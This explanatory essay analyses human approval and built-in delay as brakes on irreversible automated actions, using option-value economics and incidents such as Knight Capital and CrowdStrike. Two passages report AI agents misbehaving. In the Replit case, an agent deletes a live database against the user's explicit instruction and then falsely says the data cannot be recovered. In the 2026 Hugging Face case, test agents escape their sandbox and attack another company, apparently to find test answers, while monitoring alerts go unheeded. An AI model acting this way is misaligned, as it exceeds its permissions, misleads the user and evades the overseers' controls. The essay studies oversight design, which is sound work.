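# Human review as a brake on fast, irreversible AI decisions

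## What does it mean to say that human review works as a brake?

Human review of AI actions means making a software system wait for a person's approval before it does something with serious consequences. Companies apply it to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out steps such as running commands, sending messages or moving money. Governments apply it to automated decisions about people. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article, counts more than forty government policies in the United States that require human oversight or involvement. The usual reason for review is that a person may notice a mistake. Another possible reason is that a person is slow, and the wait may prevent harm whatever the person decides.

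Suppose a company uses an AI agent to delete unused cloud storage. The agent has mistaken the live production database, which holds customers' orders, for a leftover test copy and is about to delete it. No recent backup exists. Before the command runs, an engineer sees a prompt to approve or refuse it.

The prompt's effect depends on what happens next. The engineer may read the command, recognise the server's name and refuse, in which case her judgement saves the database. If she is at lunch, the command may wait forty minutes, long enough for a colleague to see that the supposedly unused database is still taking orders and cancel the job. The delay then prevents the deletion, although nobody has assessed the request. If she clicks "approve" at once, out of habit, the data are lost and the prompt provides only a log entry naming someone to hold responsible.

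### The brake argument and its rival

According to the brake argument, human review reduces harm mainly by slowing action, rather than through reviewers' good judgment. The argument rests on three effects of delay. Delay keeps choices open, since a company that waits to delete a database can still decide to keep it. It also gives people time to deliberate and warning signs time to appear, such as new orders that show the database is still in use.

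Keeping choices open is worth little by itself. If nobody thinks during the forty minutes and nothing new comes to light, the engineer returns to the same choice with the same knowledge, and the company has lost forty minutes. Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the expected gain from postponing an irreversible choice when information may arrive in the meantime.

The rival view is that review is useful only when the reviewer catches errors, so approving a bad command slowly is no better than approving it quickly. A case from Michigan supports this view. The state's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and, if they did not answer, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit, which Crootof and colleagues cite, found an error rate of 93 percent. Where a human reviewer took part, 44 percent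 of the fraud allegations were wrong. The gap is large, although the reviewers still made many errors. It may not be due to their judgement alone, because the cases they saw may have differed from the rest and checking a case by hand also takes longer.

A little notation makes the disagreement exact. Let *q* be the detection rate, the share of harmful actions that someone or something stops before they take effect. Let *a* be the share that events during the wait would stop whatever the reviewer answers, and let *r* be the share of the remaining harmful actions that the reviewer refuses. Then

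*q* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*r*.

With invented values of *a* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.2, the detection rate *q* is 0.44, and a wait with no reviewer would achieve 0.3. Someone who accepts the brake argument expects *a* to make up most of *q*, while someone who accepts the rival view expects *a* to be close to zero. Both must also account for the false alarm rate *f*, the share of harmless actions that review wrongly stops.

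The effects of delay and judgement are hard to separate, because *r* may rise with the length of the wait. If an engineer misses the server's name in her first minute of reading and spots it in her fifth, both time and judgement contributed to the catch. A fair test would therefore include one condition with a wait but no reviewer, and another with a reviewer but no wait.

Whether review works through delay or through judgement matters because reviewers often do badly. Crootof and colleagues report that humans in the loop are frequently ineffective, and they name rubber-stamping and automation bias among the causes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when there is evidence that it is wrong. If review is valuable only for the reviewer's judgement, these findings come close to condemning it. The brake argument can survive them because it rests on delay, but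 only where the poor reviewer is also slow. Many requests in a row produce approval fatigue, which is a decline in attention, and an engineer who approves each prompt in half a second adds neither judgement nor delay. This weakens the brake argument as a case for *human* review, since nothing guarantees that the human will be slow.

### Forms of delay and degrees of irreversibility

A human in the loop is a person who must approve an action before the system can complete it. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself, and can interrupt it. In the database case, an engineer on the loop would have to notice the deletion and stop it while the command was running, which may leave her a second or less. Crootof and colleagues use "in the loop" more broadly, for anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision, including many people whom others would place on the loop. The narrower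 sense suits the brake argument better, because review is certain to delay an action only when the system needs a person's approval.

Designers can also build the wait in different ways, and each keeps a different part of what review supplies.

| Arrangement | How it works | If nobody responds | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | The action stays halted until a person says yes | The database survives | Judgement, a responsible person, and as much time as that person takes |
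| Veto window | The action goes ahead after a fixed period unless someone stops it | The database goes when the period ends | A fixed amount of time, and judgement if anyone looks |
| Timed delay | The action waits for a set length and needs no decision from anyone | The database goes when the wait ends | Time alone |

An action is irreversible if its effects can't be undone at a cost that is small compared with the harm. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree. If losing the database would cost the company $1 million and restoring it from last night's backup costs $2,000, the deletion is reversible for practical purposes, even though today's orders are lost. If the company would have to reconstruct the records by hand for $600,000, the deletion is irreversible. The degree can also change over time, such as when the last good backup expires after thirty days. In Michigan, the state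 eventually reversed some 44,000 fraud cases and refunded $21 million, but the refunds could not undo the months in which people were unable to pay their rent.

### Wiener on speed and control

The worry behind the brake argument is older than AI agents. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), set it out in *Science* in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He argued that human slowness can nullify human control, contrary to the assumption of his day that machines must remain subject to the people who made them and open to their interference at any time. Machines work far faster than people within their range, so we may understand what a machine is doing only long after it has finished, when criticism is of no use. His example is a driver whose car may already have hit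 a wall by the time he reacts to what he sees and brakes.

An operator who has the power to stop a machine may still be unable to tell, until too late, when to use it. Wiener argued that human action depends on feedback, and that it fails without information just as it fails without strength. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense what position his body is in.

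Another of his examples shows that speed is only part of the problem. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt with stock he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory doesn't operate in milliseconds, but the harm still builds up faster than the owner learns of it. An hour's pause at the start would not have helped him, because a delay has to be long enough for the relevant information to arrive.

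Wiener wrote that if we use a machine whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that we lack the data to intervene before it is complete, we had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one we really desire. He did not conclude that a person should review each action. An approval gate is meant to restore the chance to intervene by making the machine wait for a person. Human slowness, which Wiener counted as a defect in control, becomes an advantage only when the machine has to wait. The system must also be able to wait without harm building up. That is usually possible before a database is deleted, but not when a car is heading for a wall.

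### Nine reasons to put a person in the loop

Legislators who require a human in the loop seldom explain what the human is supposed to do. Crootof and colleagues therefore list nine roles. They call the list illustrative, and one person may fill several roles.

Several of the roles concern judgement. In a *corrective* role, the person improves the system's decisions by fixing factual errors, adapting a sound general rule to an unusual case, or countering bias. In a *resilience* role, the person takes over or shuts the system down when it fails. In a *justificatory* role, the person gives reasons for the decision to the people it affects.

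The *accountability* role puts someone in place to bear legal or moral liability. In the similar *stand-in* role, a person's presence serves as proof that someone has acted on the risks of automation, whether or not that presence helps. Three other roles have little to do with catching or slowing a bad action. A *dignitary* role spares people the indignity of being judged by a machine, a *warm body* role preserves a job, and an *interface* role helps users deal with the system. The *friction* role is the only one concerned with time.

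The passage on friction, barely a page long, suggests that "humans' relative slowness may be viewed as a benefit" because many harms arise from algorithmic speed. It adds that requiring a human may usefully slow either a system's operation or its adoption. One example is the checkbox on which a web user certifies that she is not a robot. It delays her a little, but it mainly keeps automated programs out, so it is more a filter than a brake. Another is a rule that a human must approve each trade in high-frequency trading, where computers buy and sell in fractions of a second. The benefit here comes entirely from the delay, so the approver need not know anything about shares, though such a rule would also come close to ending high-frequency trading. The passage also suggests that human involvement can make automated systems less interoperable and so slow their spread, but this concerns adoption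 and does not affect whether a system deletes a given database. The passage thus establishes that friction is a distinct purpose, which a reviewer can serve without being right, but it does not measure how much harm friction prevents.

Crootof and colleagues also argue that a person's role determines what powers she needs. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who justifies a decision needs to understand it but doesn't need the power to change it. By the same reasoning, a person in a friction role needs only the power to delay a decision, and must delay it for long enough. A responsibility role requires more, because a person can fairly answer for a decision only if she had the power, information, judgement and time to make it. An engineer who faces a stream of prompts, with a few seconds for each, doesn't have enough time. She is what the researchers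 M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who is there to take the blame.

### Delay as a design choice

The passage on friction cites *Desirable Inefficiency*, a 2018 article by Ohm, a law professor, and Frankle, a computer scientist, for the idea that slowing a system can be useful. Ohm and Frankle observed that engineers, who are trained to eliminate waste, had begun to build it in on purpose. They distinguish a "basic" problem, which has a mechanical test of success, from a related "enhanced" problem, in which success depends on human judgement or values. A system is desirably inefficient if it spends more time, energy or space on the basic problem than it needs to, in order to solve the enhanced one. For the storage agent, the basic problem is to remove the listed databases, which a machine can check, and the enhanced problem is to remove only what nobody will miss.

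Their leading example is the stock exchange IEX, which sends all communication with traders through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable, delaying it by 350 microseconds. That is long enough for an order to reach the other exchanges before a high-frequency trader can learn of it at IEX and race ahead, a practice that IEX regards as unfair and the traders defend. No person reviews anything during the delay, so a wait can change outcomes without human judgement. But the cable works by removing one party's head start. It gives nobody time to think, so it doesn't support the claim that people decide better after a pause.

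A phone's passcode lock is closer to the database case. Its delay falls mostly on the conduct it is meant to stop. The phone imposes a wait of a fraction of a second after one wrong entry, and of many seconds or minutes after several. An owner who mistypes the code hardly notices, but the waits make it impractical for a thief to try thousands of codes.

Human review only partly fits the concept. Ohm and Frankle exclude systems that only slow a computer to the speed of its user, such as a racing game that runs slowly enough for someone to play it. A prompt that stays on the screen only so that the engineer can read it would fall under that exclusion. A prompt that holds the command back to protect data people still need fits the concept better.

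Ohm and Frankle also want regulators to impose delays. They imagine a rule that makes every facial recognition service wait an hour before responding, as if its server were on Mars, so that a predator at a playground could not use it to win a child's trust. They argue that a delay, unlike a ban, can be adjusted. If an hour proved too short, the regulator could lengthen the delay to eight hours, as if the server were on Neptune. If it proved too long, the regulator could cut it to 1.3 seconds, as if the server were on the Moon. The law could require a review of the delay every six months.

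Delaying an action for human review has one disadvantage compared with a tax, which can also discourage bad conduct by making it expensive. A tax raises revenue that a government can spend, while nobody gains the time lost to a delay. If an AI agent that manages storage must wait an hour before each of a hundred deletions, and ninety-nine of them are harmless, the benefit of preventing the one harmful deletion has to outweigh all hundred hours of delay.

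## Why can waiting before an irreversible action be worth its cost?

Preventing one harmful deletion may or may not justify a hundred hours of delay. In the 1970s, economists studying whether to build on wild land developed a method for weighing such trade-offs, which also applies to the storage agent.

Suppose the agent proposes to delete a storage volume, a block of disk space that the company rents. With probability 0.95 nobody needs the volume, and deleting it saves $100. With probability 0.05 a team still uses it and has no backup, and the deletion costs the company $1,000. (All the figures are invented.) If the agent deletes the volume at once, the company can expect

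0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = $45.

Now suppose the company could first learn for certain whether anyone uses the volume. It would delete the volume only if it was unused, for an expected value of 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 = $95. The extra $50 is the expected loss it avoids. This gain doesn't depend on pessimism or risk aversion, since deleting the volume already had a positive expected value.

### The gain from deciding later

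Arrow and Fisher called this kind of gain quasi-option value in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). The economist Claude Henry published much the same idea that year under the name "option value".

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out the model in a simple form. A planner can develop a tract of wild land now, or leave it alone and decide again later. Development is permanent. She knows what it would bring in the first period but not in the second, and by the time the second period starts she will have learned this, whatever she did in the first. Let *N* be the expected value of leaving the land alone at first if she ignores the coming information and simply picks whichever option looks better on average. Let *W* be the expected value of leaving it alone if she waits for the information and then picks whichever option has turned out better.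 Then

quasi-option value = *W* − *N*.

For the storage volume, *W* is 95 and *N* is 45, because a company that waits and learns nothing will delete the volume anyway. *W* can never be less than *N*, since someone who can choose after seeing the facts does at least as well on average as someone who must choose before. The information doesn't change the value of developing the land at once, because the planner then has nothing left to decide. The prospect of learning therefore strengthens only the case for waiting.

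Fisher and Hanemann illustrate the size of the effect with a partly hypothetical calculation about a wild relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Breeders might use the plant to produce a perennial crop, but only if the land stays wild. Fisher and Hanemann assume a 25 percent chance that preservation brings any such benefit. The expected future benefit of development in their calculation is about four times that of preservation, at $3.111 billion against $0.763 billion. The option value is still $0.328 billion, so the planner should develop now only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than that.

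A positive quasi-option value doesn't always justify waiting, because waiting has a cost. The economist A. Myrick Freeman had argued that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, replied that he had confused it with the *net* benefit of preservation, which can be negative. If waiting costs the company $60, the quasi-option value of the storage decision is still $50, but the company should delete the volume at once. Arrow and Fisher had already written in 1974, in a passage the reply quotes, that an irreversible action may still be worth taking, since irreversibility only lowers the benefits that a planner weighs against the action's costs.

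Delaying an irreversible investment can be optimal despite some costs of waiting, but not all. Later summaries can make this limit unclear. For example, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, credit Arrow, Fisher and Henry with showing that a decision-maker will optimally delay such an investment "even when there is a cost to waiting".

### A value of information for someone who has not yet acted

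*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) compares quasi-option value with the closely related value of information, which is the most a decision-maker should pay to learn something before choosing. Quasi-option value is the value of information to someone who has not yet acted, whereas the ordinary value of information allows for the possibility that acting at once is best.

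Suppose waiting for perfect news about the volume costs $20. The company's best choice is to delete at once if no news is coming, for an expected $45, and to wait if news is coming, for an expected $95 − $20 = $75. The prospect of news is therefore worth $30 to the company, while the quasi-option value is $50. If the wait costs $60, the company will delete at once either way, so the prospect of news is worth nothing, but the quasi-option value is still $50. A manager deciding whether to add a delay needs to know what the news is worth after the cost of waiting, because the quasi-option value is only the upper limit on what the delay may cost.

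Economists who study business investment similarly found that a project that is profitable today can be more profitable if the firm postpones it. In Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), a firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year. Widgets sell for $200 now, and next year the price will change permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now is worth $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth about $773, even though the firm gives up the first year's sale.

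Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two approaches are formally equivalent. They still differ in accounting, since the firm's gain of $173 already subtracts the cost of waiting and quasi-option value does not. Under both approaches, waiting has value only because the decision-maker expects to learn something while she can still postpone the action. An approval gate therefore gains nothing if nobody learns anything during the wait, or if a warning, even a perfect one, arrives after the command has run.

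### When better information does not favour waiting

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that when a choice is all-or-nothing, the more a decision-maker expects to learn, the more reason she has to wait. Better information later does not change the result of committing now, but it can improve the result of waiting and never worsens it. Most actions that a person approves or refuses are all-or-nothing, such as deleting a single volume.

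The rule can fail when the choice is a matter of degree. In one of Epstein's models, a person divides her wealth between spending and saving over three periods. Money spent in the first period is gone, so saving keeps her options open. Before the second period, she learns something about the return on her later savings. Better information gives her a reason to save more in the first period, so that she has more to invest if the news is good. But it also makes her better off in the future, which gives her a reason to spend more now. The outcome depends on her relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value to her as she grows richer. Better information leads her to save more if this measure is below 1, less if it is above 1, and the same amount if it is exactly 1.

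Epstein found a similar ambiguity for a firm that must order machines before it knows the price of its product. Narain and colleagues dispute that example, pointing out that the most flexible number of machines is not always the smallest. A firm with few machines can adjust its output later by hiring if workers can easily replace machines, but otherwise it needs many machines to keep the same freedom. On this reading, the firm moves towards flexibility in both cases. Narain and colleagues accept the savings example but consider it special, because it depends on a person who cares more about steady consumption in each period than about the total. A company that adds up its gains and losses over time doesn't have that preference, so Epstein's exception matters little for the approval of single actions.

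A more important result of Epstein's concerns a planner who decides how much farmland to pave for highways. She can pave more later but can't restore a farm. Better information leads her to pave less at first, but only if it could change what she does afterwards. If two messages would lead her to the same decision, telling them apart doesn't help her. Likewise, a warning about a storage volume is useless if the company would delete the volume anyway.

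### Imperfect warnings

Real warnings miss some harmful actions and stop some harmless ones. With detection rate *q*, false alarm rate *f* and a total delay cost of *c* dollars, the expected result of waiting is

95(1 − *f*) − 50(1 − *q*) − *c*.

Subtracting the $45 that the company could expect from deleting at once leaves the net gain from waiting:

50*q* − 95*f* − *c*.

The first term is the avoided loss. Harmful deletions cost an average of $50 per proposal (0.05 × 1,000), and waiting prevents a share *q* of that loss. The second term is the benefit lost to false alarms. Harmless deletions bring in an average of $95 per proposal (0.95 × 100), and the company loses a share *f* of that benefit. The third term covers the other costs of the delay, such as storage fees and the time of people waiting for the job to finish.

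In the earlier invented example, the detection rate is 0.44 with a reviewer and 0.3 without one. With a false alarm rate of 0.05 and a delay cost of $5, waiting with a reviewer gains 22 − 4.75 − 5 = $12.25. Waiting without one would gain $5.25 if the false alarm rate and delay cost stayed the same. In this example, the delay would be worthwhile even without a reviewer, but adding one would more than double the gain.

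Raising the false alarm rate by one percentage point costs almost twice as much as raising the detection rate by one point saves. This is because harmless deletions are nineteen times as common as harmful ones, even though a false alarm loses only $100 and a missed harm loses $1,000. A reviewer who refuses deletions at random has a detection rate *q* equal to the false alarm rate *f*, and loses the company money even if the delay is free. A reviewer who refuses every deletion leaves the company $45 worse off per volume than having no review, before counting the cost of the delay.

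Under the formula, a warning should stop the deletion only if it raises the probability of harm above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent, which it does exactly when 50*q* is greater than 95*f*. A warning that raises the probability from 5 to 8 percent, for example, should not stop the deletion. This assumes that stopping the deletion cancels it permanently. If someone can check the volume and delete it the next day, a false alarm leads only to the check and a day's delay, which together may cost far less than $100.

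### How long to wait

A longer wait catches more harmful deletions and costs more. Suppose that warnings about a harmful deletion arrive at random at a constant rate of *r* per hour. (The previous section used *r* for the share of harmful actions that a reviewer refuses; here it is the rate of warnings.) The chance that at least one arrives within *t* hours is

*q* = 1 − exp(−*rt*).

Suppose also that someone acts on every warning, that there are no false alarms, and that each hour of the planned wait costs *k* dollars. The net gain is then 50(1 − exp(−*rt*)) − *kt*. The first hour does the most good, because each later hour can catch only what the earlier ones missed. After *t* hours, waiting longer avoids losses at a rate of 50*r* exp(−*rt*) dollars an hour and adds costs at a rate of *k*. The company should stop waiting when the two are equal, which happens at

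*t* = ln(50*r*/*k*)/*r*.

If 50*r* is no greater than *k*, even the first minute of waiting loses at least as much as it gains, so the best wait is zero.

With *r* = 0.5, a warning takes two hours on average. If each hour of waiting costs $5, the best wait is about 3.2 hours. It catches 80 percent of harmful deletions and avoids $40 in expected losses at a cost of $16, for a net gain of about $24. Waiting ten hours would catch 99 percent of harmful deletions but leave the company slightly worse off than not waiting at all. If an engineer clicks "approve" after half a second, the expected gain from the delay is less than a cent.

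How quickly warnings arrive has a less obvious effect on the best length of wait. In the following table, each hour of delay costs $5.

| Average time until a warning | Best wait | Harmful deletions caught | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | None | 0% | $0 |
| 5 hours | 3.5 hours | 50% | $8 |
| 2 hours | 3.2 hours | 80% | $24 |
| 12 minutes | 47 minutes | 98% | $45 |

Waiting is most useful when signs of trouble appear quickly, and the wait can then be short. When a warning takes ten hours on average, the company does best not to wait at all, even though waiting half a day would catch most of the harmful deletions.

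The absence of a warning is also evidence that the deletion is harmless. After 3.2 quiet hours, the probability that it is harmful has fallen from 5 percent to about 1 percent, so waiting longer is no longer worth $5 an hour. This assumes that every harmful deletion would eventually produce a warning. If half of them never do, the best wait falls to 1.8 hours and the net gain to about $6. The constant rate is also a simplification, because a volume that only the monthly accounts use may show no activity for weeks and then show it all at once.

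### Four conditions, and the appeal to "option value"

According to these formulas, a wait is worth its cost only if four conditions hold:

1. The action is hard to undo.
2. Relevant information will arrive during the wait.
3. Someone will act on it.
4. Waiting is safe.

If the team could restore the volume for $20, the expected loss from deleting it immediately would be $1 instead of $50, so waiting could save at most $1 on average. When a mistake can be undone cheaply, waiting gains little, even if mistakes are common.

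When *q* is zero, there is nothing to learn, so the second condition fails. An OECD chapter on quasi-option value lists the opportunity to learn as a third requirement, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, but Fisher and Hanemann conceded in 1985 that this is unrealistic, since somebody usually has to spend money or effort to get it. New orders in a database appear by themselves, but an engineer who wonders whether another team owns a volume has to ask. Sometimes the only way to learn an action's effects is to take it, so waiting does not reveal them.

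The third condition is easy to overlook because the economists assume it when they calculate *W*. They assume that the planner picks the better option once she knows the facts. If the command runs when a timer expires, regardless of what has come to light, nobody makes that choice, and the value of waiting falls to *N* minus the cost of the delay. The choice doesn't have to be a reviewer's, since a colleague who can cancel the job is enough, as is a program that cancels it when the volume shows activity.

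Waiting is safe if the system can pause without harm building up or the chance to act disappearing. Any harm that does build up counts toward *c*, and it can easily exceed $50.

An action being irreversible and still available later is not enough to justify waiting. People who urge caution often rely on just these two premises when they argue for holding off to preserve option value. The first premise meets the first condition, and the second meets part of the fourth. They still need to show that someone will learn something during the wait, that someone would act on it, and that waiting gains more than it costs. An irreversible action may also put little at stake. If the chance of losing the $1,000 were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 20, the expected loss would again be $1, and at $5 an hour the company should not wait at all.

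Another problem with the argument is that its premises will be just as true tomorrow, so a company that accepted it every day would never delete anything. It would keep paying for the delay and never collect the $45 it could have expected on the first day.

Still, the appeal to option value corrects a real mistake, which is to assume that an action should be taken now because it is beneficial on average. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, replaced uncertain future benefits with their averages in this way. But someone who wants to delay a deletion needs to do more than mention option value. She needs to explain what waiting would reveal and how it could change the decision. She might say that the payroll job runs at noon, and that the storage team will then see whether it reads this volume and can cancel the deletion scheduled for one.

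## Do warning signs appear soon enough for a pause to matter?

The storage team knows the payroll job runs at noon, so it can choose a delay that lasts until then. People who supervise a fast system rarely have such a timetable. Whether a pause would help depends on two lengths of time. The harm time, *h*, runs from the start of an action until its effects become hard to undo. The detection time, *d*, runs from the moment the system is ready to act until someone who can stop it understands that something is wrong.

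Some warning signs appear whether or not the action goes ahead. For example, customers keep placing orders in a database that an agent is about to delete. A pause of length *p* delays the harm but not these signs, so people can prevent the harm if *d* is less than *p* + *h*. If the deletion takes a second (*h*) and a colleague needs forty minutes to notice the orders (*d*), a pause of forty minutes is just long enough. The previous section's formula for the best waiting time assumed signs of this kind.

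Some warning signs appear only after the action. For example, people may not learn that a storage volume matters until it has been deleted and a program fails. A pause before the action delays these signs and the harm equally, so even a long pause won't help people notice the problem before the harm occurs. They can still limit the damage if it builds up slowly enough for them to stop the action partway.

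### The Soviet missile alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported the launch of an American missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. A missile from the United States would have taken roughly half an hour to arrive, and Petrov reported a malfunction within minutes. The timings come from interviews he gave years later, so they are less certain than those of the later cases.

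He had little evidence when he made that report. Five missiles seemed too few for a first strike. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it, and a group of operators told him they had registered no missiles. Ground radar could have given much better evidence, but only after any missiles had risen above the horizon. By his own account, about 23 minutes passed before he could be sure nothing had happened. The satellite system had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust.

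Petrov judged the alarm false before any confirmation came, although people often tell the story as if he had waited for it. The chain of command was the brake, because the satellites could not launch anything and each officer who had to pass on the alarm used up some minutes. If Petrov had reported a real attack, his superiors would still have had some of the half hour left, and the radar would have shown no missiles before they were due to arrive. His superiors might have waited for the radar, or they might have ordered a launch first, since a country that expects to lose its own missiles has a reason to fire them early. Nobody can say which was more likely.

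### Five seconds in the flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in what traders call the flash crash. A fund manager had set a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. In the thirteen minutes from 2:32 p.m., the program sold about 35,000 of them, worth some $1.9 billion. All long-term sellers together sold more than 80,000 contracts in that time, while long-term buyers bought only about 50,000.

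At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. According to the official report, as quoted by Mother Jones (2010), selling pressure eased somewhat and buying interest grew during the pause. Trading resumed at 2:45:33 and prices stabilised.

No person started the five-second pause or approved the restart. IFM (2011) explains that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trade could go through. The safeguard is meant to prevent a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the next investor's level. Five seconds would let offers to buy collect instead of meeting the sales one at a time, though it would give few people time to think about the value of American companies. The useful information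 was in the orders themselves, which computers could both send and read.

In slides from the month of the crash, the regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), date the start of the rebound to the pause (SEC and CFTC, 2010). It is less clear whether the pause caused the rebound. IFM notes that the safeguard triggered exactly when the contract reached its lowest price of the day. A device that triggers only after extreme falls will often do so just before a recovery, even if it has no effect.

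The recovery didn't depend on the original seller stopping, which is evidence in favour of the pause. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51. Buyers had returned before then. Without the halt, the price would probably have fallen further, since stop-loss orders were waiting below it, but one afternoon's record can't show how much further.

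The five-second pause also covered only one futures contract. A second shortage of buyers, in individual shares, began at about 2:45. The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports more than 20,000 trades between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices over 60 percent away from their values moments earlier. The pause did not directly help people whose shares sold at those prices.

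### Knight Capital and the unread messages

Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, had no such safeguard when its own software went wrong on 1 August 2012. Its router, the program that sends customers' orders to the exchanges, contained old code that could not recognise when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. The SEC found that in the first 45 minutes after the market opened, the router sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 small customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and owed about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

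Knight's loss averaged about $10 million a minute. It did not build up evenly, because the final amount also depended on the prices at which Knight could sell the shares. If it had, a halt after five minutes would have saved roughly $410 million. The harm was gradual enough that even a late halt would have been very valuable.

At Knight Capital, warning signs appeared before the harm. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, an internal system began sending staff automatic emails about an error in the router at around 8:01 a.m., and it sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Staff therefore had almost an hour and a half in which someone could have kept the router switched off. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, nobody did because Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and its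 staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

A longer wait would not have helped Knight. If the market had opened at 10:30 that day, the emails would presumably have sat unread for another hour. How quickly Knight detected the problem depended on who received the messages and what they took them to be, and very little on how much time they had.

The people who did respond, once the market was open, made things worse at first. According to the SEC's order, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which spread the fault to those servers too. They were trying to diagnose the problem while the router completed almost 1,500 trades a second. A halt would have let them look for the cause without losing more money while they searched. Triggering one would not have required much intelligence, because a program that compared the size of the customers' orders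 with the number of shares traded could have raised the alarm within seconds.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside the Windows operating system. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out a faulty update, and its customers' computers began to crash. CrowdStrike says it withdrew the update 78 minutes later. That was fairly quick, given that the company had to notice the crashes, connect them to its update and reverse it, but Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million machines. Withdrawing it did not fix computers that had already crashed, and in many cases someone had to go to the machine and repair it by hand.

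The harm time was therefore a few minutes for each computer, and the crash was both the harm and the first clear sign of it. If CrowdStrike had held the update for two hours without anyone testing it, the same computers would have crashed starting at 06:09 instead.

An unplanned delay, rather than a reviewer, protected some computers. Machines that were switched off at 04:09 and came online after 05:27 never received the faulty file, because other computers had crashed first and CrowdStrike had acted on what it learned from them. Staged releases rely on the same reasoning, sending an update to a small group of machines before the rest.

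### Replit and the database that came back

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Lemkin reported this on social media.

Commands of this kind take seconds to run, and no outside event was about to reveal the mistake. Lemkin already knew that he did not want his data deleted, and the only fact he lacked was that the agent was about to delete it. An approval prompt would have alerted him immediately. A silent one-hour delay would have helped only if he happened to look at the agent's queue of commands. A prompt both holds the action back and alerts someone that it is coming, and these two functions are easy to confuse.

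After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. He tried anyway and recovered it. The deletion was therefore reversible in the sense used here, although Lemkin believed for a while that it was not.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best documented AI case lasted much longer than any of these. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The agents worked inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to look for the answers to their test. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

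| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet against OpenAI's rules | An internal team saw instances of this at around the same time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported suspicious activity | On-call staff advised that the test run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity overloaded an internal service, and a second alert followed | OpenAI took the service offline and closed the gaps it had found |
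| 7–8 July | Agents regained access to the internet the day after tests resumed | Nobody stopped them |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and responded |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were behind it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | A further alert reported unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began to stop the test runs |
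| 20–21 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack | It informed Hugging Face, and then the public |

The attack was fast. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a forensic timeline of about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports from a talk by OpenAI that, once the agents could run code on one of Hugging Face's servers, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator control of several clusters, or groups of linked servers.

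It is less certain how long Hugging Face took to notice. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, places the detection "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a newspaper report that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. Both can be right only if the attack continued after the last action that Hugging Face recovered. On either account, the company noticed within two or three days of the first entry, but the agents did much of the damage in half a day, most of which fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

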